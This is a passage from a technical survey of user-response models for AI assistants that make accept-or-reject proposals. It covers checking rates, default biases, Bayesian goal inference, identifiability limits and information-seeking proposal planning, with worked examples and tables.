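As a proposal gets worse, acceptance falls towards zero in the first model with a positive λ, but never falls below (1 − c)u in the mixture. Suppose that a command to delete a production database is worth −10 and κ is 1. For the first model to produce 86% acceptance, λ would have to be about 11.8, and the same user would then accept a proposal worth −5 about 99.9% of the time. The mixture produces 86% acceptance if the user checks about 14% of prompts, catches the problem whenever they check, and accepts every prompt they don't check.

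On those assumptions, Anthropic's figures imply that testers checked about 17% of prompts early in a session and about 5% after fifty. So c shouldn't be constant, and several models could explain why it might change.

Huang and colleagues suggest a common form for the probability of finding an error with effort s, φ(s) = 1 − e^(−rs), where r is the worker's skill at checking (they write α). Suppose that catching an error is worth 8, as in the earlier example, and each unit of effort costs 1. A worker who maximises (1 − p_a) · 8 · φ(s) − s will catch a share

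1 − 1/(8r(1 − p_a))

of the AI's errors, or none if that number is negative. With r = 2, the worker catches 82% of errors when the AI is right 65% of the time and 38% when it is right 90% of the time. Above about 94% accuracy, the worker stops checking altogether. That share plays the part of c for bad proposals.

What matters to the worker is the accuracy they believe the AI has. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates people who choose among working alone, accepting an AI's answer unchecked and verifying it, with Boltzmann probabilities over the three. Leaving aside answers that are partly right, verifying beats unchecked acceptance by

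w · e · p − k

where w is the believed chance that the answer is wrong, e the chance of noticing, p the chance of then solving the task alone, and k the cost of checking. With e = 0.7, p = 0.8, k = 0.1 and the sharpness of 10 that Biswas uses, a user choosing between the two would check 39% of the time if they believed that 10% of answers were wrong. If they believed that 40% were wrong, they would check 78% of the time.

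In Biswas's simulation, users learn most about the AI when they verify its answers. Unchecked use gives them a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism, so people who stop checking get little evidence that they should resume. When users could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and this made them more inclined to do the same, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.31 to 0.51.

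*PA-User* (2026) simulates a user who accepts, verifies or discards pieces of content, and it adds stakes and fatigue. Each check uses up part of an effort budget. The stakes are 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for casual explanations, and a user who sees no stakes anywhere accepts everything. A shrinking budget would be one way to reproduce the decline over Anthropic's sessions, but nobody seems to have fitted such a model to that data.

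Advice can stop people from checking. Chen and colleagues analyse a fully rational person who receives AI advice and can then pay for more information before acting. Advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision if the world has only two possible states, but it can if there are three. In their example, a treatment helps a little in one condition, helps a lot in another and does harm in a third. Advice may leave the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision. A designer who adds a persuasive explanation to a proposal should therefore not assume that c stays the same.

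### Users with an idea of their own

All the formulas above except Çelikok and colleagues' compare the proposal with leaving things as they are. Often the user has something else in mind. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, model an advised user in two stages. The user first picks an action a, with probability

p₁(a) ∝ p(a) exp(β₁Q(a))

where p(a) is a prior over actions and Q(a) is the user's own estimate of the long-run value of a. The assistant recommends a′, and the user switches to it with probability

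P(a → a′) = σ(β₂[Q(a′) − Q(a)])

The two steps have separate sharpness parameters because choosing between two options is easier than searching through all of them. The probability that the user ends up with the recommended action is

p₁(a′) + Σ_{a≠a′} p₁(a) · P(a → a′)

This changes what a rejection implies. Suppose a refactor would improve the present code by 2, but the user already plans a rewrite worth 3. With β₂ = 2, the user accepts the refactor only 12% of the time. If a Boltzmann rule with the same sharpness compared the refactor with the present code instead, it would predict 98% acceptance. An assistant using that rule would take the rejection as strong evidence that the user dislikes refactoring, even though the user wants a more thorough one.

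The model also separates agreement from influence, because the term p₁(a′) covers users who would have chosen the recommended action anyway. This distinction mattered in the medical experiments. In the study of ear images, clinicians usually switched when they disagreed with the AI, but they left about 70% of their diagnoses unchanged, mostly because they already agreed with it.

The same caution applies to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which 78.6% of responses did not change after an AI recommendation. This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it seems, even though the recommendations were right 76% of the time and people's first answers only 61%. Under one of the updating models fitted in the study, about half the responses would stay the same even if first answers and recommendations were both random, and the expected share is higher when the two tend to agree,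 as they did here.

De Peuter and Kaski's switching step favors neither the advice nor the user's own idea by default, so a user who finds them equally good switches half the time. A designer could add a λ to that step for people who trust the assistant more or less than themselves. The model also assumes that users form their own idea before they see the advice. Someone who opens a coding tool and finds a finished patch may never have formed one, in which case the checking mixture seems to describe their behavior better.

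### Users who overlook, forget or look only a short way ahead

A user can weigh options sensibly and still choose badly because some options never come to mind. De Peuter and Kaski simulate people planning a day trip from 100 places of interest. About half of the people have an anchoring bias and will not consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. In the information-cost model, these missing options have a default of exactly zero, so no gain is large enough to make the user choose them. The assistant has to learn whether a user has this bias. In the simulations, an assistant that inferred which users had it did significantly better after 11 interactions than one that assumed everybody did or one that assumed nobody did.

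In these trips, bad advice did little damage because the simulated users tended to reject it. De Peuter and Kaski warn that other biases may lead people to follow bad advice, and that an assistant can account for this only if its user model includes those biases.

Forgetting produces a different pattern. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user whose memory of past observations and actions decays. A memory process f_η turns the true history into a corrupted one, where η is the user's rate of forgetting (θ in the paper). The user then reasons sensibly from the corrupted history, applying Bayes' rule correctly, arriving at a mistaken belief b̃, and choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(τQ(b̃, a)), where τ is a sharpness parameter.

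They simulate this user in a T-shaped maze, where an object in a side room shows which arm holds the reward. With perfect memory, the user looks at the object once and walks to the correct arm. At η = 0.4, the user learns to look for longer, and at η = 0.7, the user forgets on the way and goes back to check. A user with no memory doesn't look at the object and guesses. A Boltzmann model would treat the return trip as noise, although going back is a sensible way to cope with forgetting.

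An observer that knew the form of the memory process recovered the forgetting rate η accurately within 100 steps. Before then, it had trouble telling 0.4 from 0.6, because different rates of forgetting can lead to the same actions. The simulated users followed the assumed memory process, so η would probably be harder to infer for real users.

For proposals, the simplest version is σ(κΔV(b̃)), where ΔV(b̃) is the gain the user expects given what they remember. A user who has forgotten that an agent copied raw invoice rows into a file may approve sending the file. A reminder would help this user, but a shorter request would not. Hossain and colleagues' results don't show that forgetting caused mistakes, because volunteers with a chronological log did about equally well on long and short workflows. However, the log may have made remembering unnecessary. The same formula, with a belief based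 on partial information, describes users who never saw a relevant fact, but they need a fuller, separate treatment.

Limits on planning also change the ΔV the user acts on. De Peuter and Kaski simulate people who manage stock using a single guess of future demand, which is too high for optimists and too low for pessimists. Çelikok and colleagues simulate people who misjudge probabilities, and others who discount a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + γt). This hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's preferences as an event approaches. Suppose a refactor costs 3 in disruption at once and brings a benefit of 10 ten weeks later, with γ = 0.5 per week. Today the benefit feels worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so the user rejects the refactor. If asked to schedule it for ten weeks from now, the same user compares a cost of 0.5 with a benefit of 0.9 and agrees. When the date arrives, they will want to cancel.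 Both answers follow from the user's discounting, and an assistant that averaged them would learn little about either.

### Users who answer in order to teach

The models so far assume that a user's answer reflects what the user wants but isn't chosen to inform the assistant. A user who knows that the assistant is learning may choose an answer for what it will convey. Lazarski and Fisac model this in layers, starting with a Boltzmann user who ignores the assistant. The first assistant interprets behaviour as if it came from that user. A teaching user anticipates how this assistant will react and picks the action with the best joint result. The final assistant assumes it is dealing with the teaching user.

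Their example uses building blocks, but it carries over to proposals. Suppose the assistant offers a small patch. Users who want a quick fix have one best response, which is to accept. Users who want tidy code don't care about the patch and are equally happy to accept or reject it. If the assistant gives probability b to the quick-fix goal and sees an acceptance, then even for perfectly rational users the first assistant's belief rises only to

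2b/(1 + b)

If b was 0.2, it rises to one third. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If b starts below one third, no single response can persuade the assistant that the user probably wants a quick fix.

The ceiling disappears when users choose their responses to teach the assistant. Users who want tidy code lose nothing by rejecting the patch, so they reject it to signal their goal. Only someone who wants a quick fix would then accept it, so the final assistant is certain of the user's goal after one response. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this pair of strategies is optimal when every goal has its own signalling actions and the user loses nothing by signalling.

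Those conditions are hard to meet when the user can only accept or reject, because two responses can separate at most two goals in one step. Signalling also often requires the user to give up something useful, such as a patch they reject to show that they want something bigger. The model probably suits comments and hand edits better, since they give users more ways to signal.

The larger risk is that the user isn't teaching at all. A person who wants tidy code but accepts the patch because they don't mind it will leave the final assistant certain of the wrong goal. Lazarski and Fisac mention earlier criticism along these lines. They reply that an assistant that assumes the user is teaching responds more readily to what people do, which leaves them with more control. This is an advantage if the user notices the mistake and can correct it at the next step, but it does little for users who approve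 proposals without reading them.

### Which model to start with

A user's responses alone cannot show which model of the user is correct. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's goal and a model of their behaviour from what they do. In the distance-penalty example, a 31% acceptance rate for the refactor fits a user who gains 4 from it and faces a penalty of 4.8 for checking it, but it fits equally well a user who has no trouble checking and would lose 0.8 from the refactor. The difference matters because the assistant should propose smaller steps to the first user but drop the idea for the second.

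*Supervised Reward Inference* also cites work by Skalse and Abate showing that, even with unlimited data, inference under the Boltzmann assumption identifies the best policy only if people take the best action more often than any other. Anthropic's testers did not take the best action most often.

For an accept-or-reject interface, a reasonable starting point is the checking mixture with a default inside it:

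P(accept) = c · σ(κΔV + λ) + (1 − c) · u

Proposals of known quality help estimate c, u and λ, and offering the same change in two sizes shows how λ varies with distance. The other models are worth adding when there is a specific reason to expect the problem they describe. For example, users may forget things in long workflows, and expert users may have rival ideas.

| Why the response misleads | Model | Probability of acceptance | What it misses |
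|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Boltzmann rule | σ(βΔV) | Any lean towards yes or no |
| Large changes take too long to check, so the user says no | Distance penalty | σ(κΔV − αg(d)) | Frequent acceptance of bad proposals |
| Refusing is more trouble than accepting | Positive default | σ(κΔV + λ), with λ > 0 | Acceptance of disasters nobody read |
| The user does not look | Checking mixture | cσ(κΔV) + (1 − c)u | Changes in c, unless modelled separately |
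| The user prefers their own idea | Two-stage advice | p₁(a′) + Σ p₁(a)σ(β₂[Q(a′) − Q(a)]), summed over a ≠ a′ | Users who had no idea beforehand |
| Some options never come to mind | Restricted set of options | Zero outside the set | Mild reluctance |
| The user has forgotten something | Memory-limited user | σ(κΔV), with ΔV based on what the user remembers | Facts the user never saw |
| Later benefits count for too little | Hyperbolic discounting | σ(κΔV), with gains t steps away divided by 1 + γt | Errors about the present |
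| The user cannot see a relevant fact | Partial observation | σ(κΔV), with ΔV based on what the user sees | Failure to read what is visible |
| The user answers in order to teach | Pedagogic user | Depends on how the assistant will interpret the answer | Users who are not teaching |

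## Updating the belief about the goal after each response

The assistant applies Bayes' rule to every answer, using the response model the designer chose. How far its belief should move depends heavily on whether the user really checks proposals. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the user has goal A (tidy code) or goal B (a quick fix), each with probability one half. The assistant proposes refactors worth +2 under A and −2 under B, and the sharpness κ is 1.

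### What an acceptance is worth

If the user checks every refactor carefully, they accept with probability σ(2) = 0.88 under A and σ(−2) = 0.12 under B. An acceptance is then 7.4 times as likely under A, so it raises the assistant's belief in A from 0.5 to 0.88. Each further acceptance multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, so after three in a row the odds are about 400 to 1 and the belief is 0.998.

Now suppose the user checks only one refactor in five, deciding afresh each time, and accepts the rest unread. The acceptance probabilities become

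under A: 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 = 0.976

under B: 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.824

An acceptance is now only 1.18 times as likely under A. The correct belief in A is 0.54 after one acceptance and 0.62 after three.

A rejection from this user is as strong evidence as one from a careful user. This user never rejects a proposal unread, so the probability of a rejection is 0.2 × 0.12 under A and 0.2 × 0.88 under B. The 0.2 cancels, and the rejection favours B by 7.4 to 1. It would take about 12 acceptances from this user to outweigh one rejection.

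An assistant that wrongly assumes the user checks proposals carefully does not correct its belief about the goal as it gets more data. Suppose the goal is B, and the user accepts eight of ten proposals and rejects two, which is close to the average for this user. The assistant gives every answer the same weight and ends up with odds of about 160,000 to 1 for A, when the correct odds are about 14 to 1 for B.

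### The answer that goes against the default

Some users read each proposal but are still biased towards accepting or rejecting. If the default log-odds λ is +3, the user accepts the refactor 99.3% of the time under A and 73.1% of the time under B. An acceptance favours A by less than 1.4 to 1, while a rejection favours B by about 40 to 1.

With a default of −3, the user would instead probably reject the refactor under either goal, so one rejection should lower the belief in A only to about 0.42. An assistant that assumes no default lowers it to 0.12 after one rejection and to 0.002 after three, when the correct figure after three is 0.29.

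| User | Belief in A after one acceptance | Belief in A after one rejection | Average information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, no default | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.47 bits |
| Checks one in five, accepts the rest | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.05 bits |
| Default log-odds of +3 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.13 bits |
| Default log-odds of −3 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.13 bits |

(One bit would settle which of the two goals the user has.)

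So most of the evidence comes from the answer that goes against the user's default. For the default-response model, there is a simple reason:

ln[P(accept | A) / P(accept | B)] + ln[P(reject | B) / P(reject | A)] = κ(ΔV_A − ΔV_B) = 4

The default λ appears in both terms on the left and cancels. With no default, an acceptance and a rejection each provide 2 of the 4 units of evidence. With λ = +3, an acceptance provides 0.3 and a rejection 3.7. A default therefore moves evidence from one answer to the other, but the average answer still provides less because the more informative answer is rare. Skipping checks is worse because it reduces the total. For the user who checks one refactor in five, the two terms add up to only 2.2, a loss of nearly half the evidence.

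The large weight on a rare answer drops sharply if users sometimes give that answer by mistake or for unrelated reasons. If 2% of the clicks from the user with λ = +3 are random, a rejection favours B by about 17 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. If the user who checks one in five also rejects 5% of the refactors they don't read, the weight of a rejection falls from 7.4 to 3.4. A designer should probably cap how much a single surprising answer can move the belief, at least until someone has measured how often users misclick or say no for unrelated reasons.

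### Why the same answers fit different goals

These calculations assume that the assistant knows the user's default, λ. If it has to learn λ from the same answers, it runs into the ambiguity mentioned earlier. The log-odds of acceptance are κΔV + λ, and the assistant can learn only this sum from answers to the same proposal, however many it gets.

Suppose the user accepts refactors of this kind 73% of the time, so the sum is 1. This fits both a user with goal A and a default of −1 (2 − 1 = 1) and a user with goal B and a default of +3 (−2 + 3 = 1). Both will keep accepting at the same rate, so the assistant can distinguish them only by its prior. Unchecked acceptance creates the same ambiguity. A user with goal B who checks about 13.5% of refactors accepts 88% of them, the same rate as a careful user with goal A.

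A milder ambiguity is that the answers fix values only up to a scale, because doubling every value and halving κ changes no acceptance probability. This doesn't affect which proposal ranks higher, but it matters if the assistant has to weigh a proposal against something measured in fixed units, such as an hour of the user's time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats ambiguity as a separate problem from having the wrong user model. Even an assistant that knows exactly how goals lead to behaviour can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour.

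The honest way to handle an unknown default is to keep a joint belief over the goal θ and the user's habits, here written h:

b_new(θ, h) ∝ b(θ, h) · P(response | proposal, θ, h)

De Peuter and Kaski do this for goals and biases, and Zhu and colleagues do it for the goal, the distance penalty and κ. In the running example, suppose the user is equally likely to check every refactor or only one in five. A single rejection lowers the belief in A to 0.12 and raises the probability that the user is careful to 0.83, because careful users reject more often. After eight acceptances and two rejections, the belief in A is 0.46. The assistant cannot tell a careful user with goal A who made two mistakes from a careless user with goal B. This is far better than being certain of the wrong goal, but after ten answers the assistant has learned almost nothing about what the user wants.

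A joint belief also helps little unless the assistant uses it well. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated tasks, where large changes were hard for users to check, an assistant that inferred each user's penalty and sharpness reached the preferred goal in 21.5% of 200 runs, compared with 20.0% for one that used population averages. When choosing proposals, neither assistant considered what it would learn from the user's answers.

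### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the general version of this problem has no solution without further assumptions. In their setup, the observer already knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person would add nothing. The observer must still split the behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", their term for whatever turns the reward into actions, including all of the person's biases.

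Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs that behaviour whatever the reward is. Whatever policy the observer follows, at least one of these reward functions makes its regret at least half of the maximum possible.

This much is unsurprising, since similar theorems hold for most learning problems, and the usual answer is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to someone who approves nearly every permission prompt, these are:

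- The user wants nothing in particular, and the planner produces the clicks regardless.
- The user is perfectly rational and wants exactly the clicks they made.
- The user hates those clicks and always picks the worst option available.

Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that fits the same behaviour, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner minimises it. So preferring short explanations isn't enough even to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

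Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is not the shortest of all. If it were, the theorem would matter less. They reason that the sensible explanation has to specify the strength of every bias, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as a bias and can change their minds about it. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that they consider reasonable.

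That argument applies only to an observer that allows any planner at all. People infer each other's goals all the time and often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they did not learn from observation. Every response model in this setting contains some. For instance, requiring κ to be positive excludes the user who always picks the worst option, but not the user with goal B and a default of +3, so an assistant needs more than this requirement.

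### Assumptions and data that separate the goal from the default

Zhu and colleagues' response model makes the default depend only on the distance between the proposal and the current state. Two proposals of the same size then share the same λ, and comparing the answers removes it. Suppose the assistant also offers a mirror-image change, as large as the refactor but worth −2 under A and +2 under B. If the user accepts the refactor and rejects the mirror image, the odds move towards A by a factor of

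exp[(2 + λ) − (−2 + λ)] = e⁴ ≈ 55

whatever λ is. If the user accepts both or rejects both, the odds don't move at all, which is the right response to someone who may be clicking by habit.

The update is only as accurate as the assistant's assumption about how the user responds by default. A user might approve changes to tests without much thought but hesitate over equally long changes to a database. An assistant that assumes the same default for both will mistake this caution for a dislike of database changes.

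Proposals of known value provide the missing information more directly. In the earlier calculation from Hossain and colleagues' data, fixing the values of good and bad requests was enough to work out both κ and λ. A designer who does this decides in advance which proposals are bad, which no number of clicks could establish. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that decision adds a normative assumption.

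Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested a similar idea in simulation. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough to infer the person's reward, because a person who always minimises the opposite reward also plans consistently. So they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

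Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also came in a version with random noise. A neural network learned how the person planned, and a second step worked backwards from behaviour to reward. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum reward someone could earn by planning with the inferred reward function:

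| What the observer assumed or knew | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned planner, rewards known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Learned planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learned planner, no known rewards and no optimal starting point | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. The rows above it show that either of the extra assumptions can be enough, at least in small simulated worlds. However, when the simulated person was optimal, the learned planners earned about 87% of the maximum, while an exact model of the person's planning earned 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. On the averages above, the loss looks roughly as large as the gain over the Boltzmann assumption, but it is still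 a reason to use a simple formula with a few unknown parameters when one fits.

Known values look like the better choice for permission prompts. People who approve 86% of dangerous commands are not close to optimal, so an observer should not start by assuming that they are. The assumption of consistent planning also needs care, because Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A default measured on one may not carry over to the other.

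Response times are a third source of information, and they are most useful for detecting unchecked acceptance. Suppose nobody could check the refactor in less than a minute, and the time taken depends only on whether the user checks. An acceptance after four seconds should then leave the belief in A at 0.5. If a longer pause means an 80% chance that the user checked, an acceptance raises the belief to 0.75. The 80% would have to come from measurement, since a long pause is only weak evidence of a good check.

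Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show why information about how a person decides can help identify their goal when their behaviour can't. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think her cards are better, or she may want to lose to flatter Bob and think, from the way he is playing, that his are better. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could see whether she was calculating card probabilities or studying Bob's manner could tell them apart, provided they understood what they were looking at. Records of which files the user opened can help a coding assistant in a similar way. They show whether the user had any basis for the answer, but not what the user made of the files.

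### How wrong the response model can be

No response model will be exactly right, so designers need to know how accurate it has to be. As mentioned earlier, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality learns which behaviour is best only if people take the best action more often than any other.

The same rule applies to the running example. An assistant that assumes careful checking eventually learns the right goal if users accept bad refactors less than half the time. This requires users who accept unread refactors to check at least 57% of all refactors, and for users with a default, it requires λ to be between −2 and +2. At +3, users accept 73% of bad refactors, and the assistant eventually becomes certain that the goal is A, whatever the true goal is.

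Besides learning what is best, the assistant often needs to know which of two good proposals the user would value more. Skalse and Abate's result is much stricter for this harder task, since the Boltzmann model gets the full ranking of policies right only if its single error is in the sharpness. Suppose a refactor is worth 4 with a distance penalty of 3, and a patch is worth 2 with a penalty of 0.3. Users accept the refactor 73% of the time and the patch 85%. The assistant correctly concludes that users want both, but it ranks the patch first, although the refactor is worth twice as much.

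Skalse and Abate also show that the standard models fail if they assume the wrong discount factor. For this result, they count any difference in the best behaviour as a failure, and they expect the damage to be small when the assumed discount factor is nearly right.

Hong and colleagues proved a pessimistic and an optimistic theorem. The pessimistic one covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, and its small biases fall exactly at the few actions that the observer recorded. They consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

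The optimistic theorem requires log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the error in the user model, where c measures how strongly the logarithm curves.

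Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people, who played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily. Hong and colleagues found no sign that a small error in the model produced a very inaccurate reward estimate.

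The guarantee doesn't cover users who accept proposals unread. As a refactor gets worse, the probability that such a user accepts it levels off at 80%, so the logarithm of that probability curves upwards and breaks the condition. The theorem also assumes that the data identify the reward uniquely, but the answers to a single proposal don't.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared different kinds of modelling error. They simulated eight types of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise, in small random environments, a grid world and a driving task. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could produce worse inferences than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

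The same happens in the running example. Chan and colleagues score a belief by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal, so lower is better. If the user checks one refactor in five, the log loss is 0.69 with the prior unchanged, 0.97 on average after one update that assumes careful checking, and 0.66 after the correct update.

More encouragingly, they found that getting the type of bias right was often enough. An observer that knew a person was short-sighted, but assumed the wrong planning horizon, usually did better than one that treated the person's errors as noise. This held even when the first observer used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

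Their most surprising result is that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. In the driving task, simulated drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing about those preferences from watching them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead either merged or swerved off the road to overtake, depending on how much they valued speed. Noisy answers to proposals can be informative in a similar way. A perfectly rational user accepts every improvement, while a Boltzmann user with κ = 1 accepts a gain of 1 about 73% of the time and a gain of 3 about 95% of the time, so the acceptance rate shows how much the user values the improvement.

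Unchecked acceptance is a different kind of irrationality. It makes behaviour depend less on the goal, so even a perfect model of it can't recover what the user never expressed. A good model can still stop the assistant from drawing the wrong conclusion. In the running example, suppose users actually check one refactor in five, but the assistant uses the checking mixture with a different rate. If the assumed rate is between about 7% and 43%, the assistant eventually settles on the right goal, though sometimes slowly. At 40%, for example, evidence for goal B builds up about six times more slowly than it should when B is the true goal. At 50%, the assistant becomes certain of A when the goal is B. At 5%, it becomes certain of B when the goal is A, because it gives acceptances too little weight to balance the user's occasional rejections. In this example, a rough measurement of how often users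 check would therefore be enough to avoid the worst errors, which the assistant would still make if it assumed that users always check or almost never do.

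## Choosing the next proposal

The assistant decides what to propose, so it also decides what evidence it will get. If the user accepts a proposal, the work changes, and either answer is evidence about the user. A probe is a proposal made mainly for that evidence. A proposal can also advance the task while providing little evidence. For example, almost everybody accepts a one-line fix, so it makes a little progress but teaches the assistant almost nothing about the user.

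### Looking two proposals ahead

Zhu and colleagues call this problem ProSE, short for proposal-based sequential assistance. In each state s, the assistant picks a proposal s̃ from a set of candidates C(s). The episode ends after a fixed number of proposals, and the only reward is V_θ(s), the value of the final state. The assistant keeps a joint belief over the goal θ, the checking cost ρ and the sharpness κ.

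The ideal plan would consider every sequence of proposals and answers up to the end. There are far too many of these, so Zhu and colleagues' planner looks only two proposals ahead. Write H(s, b) for the average value of state s under belief b, and b_acc and b_rej for the beliefs after an acceptance and a rejection. With one proposal left, proposing s̃ scores

Q₁(s, b, s̃) = P(accept) · H(s̃, b_acc) + P(reject) · H(s, b_rej)

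and with two left it scores

Q₂(s, b, s̃) = P(accept) · max Q₁(s̃, b_acc, s̃′) + P(reject) · max Q₁(s, b_rej, s̃′)

where each maximum is over the second proposal s̃′. The planner picks the second proposal separately for each possible answer to the first, using the belief that the answer would produce. A first proposal can therefore score well because its answer would improve the second.

The "probe-commit" task is small enough to work through by hand. The user has one of two equally likely goals, and the assistant can make two proposals. Each goal has a halfway state one step from the start and an end state two steps away. The start is worth 0. The halfway state is worth 1 for the right goal and −3 for the wrong one, and the end state is worth 5 for the right goal and 4 for the wrong one. A coding version might involve a program that could move to either of two libraries. Fully migrating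 to either library improves the program, but converting it halfway to the wrong one leaves it worse than the original.

Take κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, and suppose for simplicity that the assistant knows all this. The acceptance probabilities for the first proposal are then:

| First proposal | User with goal 1 | User with goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway state 1 | σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.62 | σ(−3 − 0.5) = 0.03 |
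| End state 1 | σ(5 − 2) = 0.95 | σ(4 − 2) = 0.88 |

If the user accepts halfway state 1, the belief in goal 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.03), or about 0.96, and the assistant should propose end state 1 next. If the user rejects it, the belief in goal 1 falls to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.97), or about 0.28, and the assistant should propose end state 2.

The assistant learns much less by proposing end state 1 straight away, because an acceptance raises its belief in goal 1 only to 0.52. An accepted proposal is also hard to undo, because the other end state is then four steps away. Switching would carry a penalty of 8 against a gain of at most 1, so the user would accept it less than 0.1% of the time.

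Whether the assistant probes depends on how it scores the future:

| How the assistant scores a first proposal | End state 1 | Halfway state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| Two steps ahead, belief held fixed | 4.47 | 4.22 |
| Two steps ahead, belief updated after each answer | 4.51 | 4.55 |

Only the last method selects the probe. The middle method looks just as far ahead, but it scores the second proposal as if the first answer would provide no information, so its scores give no advantage to visiting a halfway state.

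In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, where the assistant also had to infer ρ and κ, the full planner probed in all 200 runs and reached the user's preferred goal in 81.5% of them. The planner with the fixed belief never probed and succeeded in 55.5%, and the one-step planner succeeded in 55.0%. These rates are reasonably close to the hand calculation, which gives 76% with the probe and 53% without it. The average final value rose much less, from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong end state is worth nearly as much as the right one.

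The planner probes with a halfway state only when the user's answer would be informative enough. When Zhu and colleagues made the wrong halfway state worth −1 instead of −3, users rejected it less reliably, and the planner proposed an end state directly. When the wrong halfway state was worth −2 or less, the planner probed every time.

### Why a likely rejection can teach the most

The probe in that task was meant to reveal the goal. An assistant may also want to learn how much the user minds checking large changes, since that determines how big later proposals can be. Under the distance-penalty model,

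P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

and this equals one half when the bracket is zero. Zhu and colleagues call the line

ΔV = ρg(d)

the acceptance frontier. Beyond it, where the penalty exceeds the gain, the user will probably say no.

How much does one answer reveal about ρ? A standard measure is Fisher information, which is larger when a small change in ρ would make a bigger difference to the probability of the answer, relative to the randomness in the answer. Write p for the probability of acceptance. For a yes-or-no answer, the Fisher information is

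I(ρ) = (∂p/∂ρ)² / [p(1 − p)]

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so ∂p/∂ρ = −κg(d) · p(1 − p). Substituting this gives

I(ρ) = κ²g(d)² · p(1 − p)

The factor g(d)² grows with distance, because ρ hardly affects the user's answer to a small change. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the user is equally likely to accept or reject, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. The answer therefore reveals little about ρ when the proposal is tiny, or when it is so large that the user is certain to refuse.

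Zhu and colleagues prove that the peak always lies beyond the acceptance frontier, where the user will probably say no. The proof considers proposals of increasing distance t along a path and assumes that the penalty eventually outgrows the gain. It then rules out the alternatives:

- Suppose the peak were at a distance where the user would probably accept. Further along the path there must be a point where acceptance falls to one half. At that point g is larger and p(1 − p) is at its maximum of one quarter, so the information is greater, which is a contradiction.
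- Suppose the peak were exactly on the frontier. There p(1 − p) is momentarily flat, because it is at its maximum, while g² is still rising. Going slightly further would therefore increase the information.

The information peaks at some intermediate distance, because it is zero at distance zero and falls back toward zero far away, where the exponential decrease of p in g outweighs the growth of g².

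In the paper's example, g(t) = t², ρ = 0.5, κ = 1 and the gain equals the distance. The frontier is at t = 2, where t = 0.5t².

| Distance t | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 0.3 |

The exact peak is near t = 3.03, where the user accepts about 17% of the time. The assistant learns roughly as much about ρ from one answer there as from three answers on the frontier or fifty at t = 1. An assistant that always made the proposal most likely to succeed would learn about ρ very slowly.

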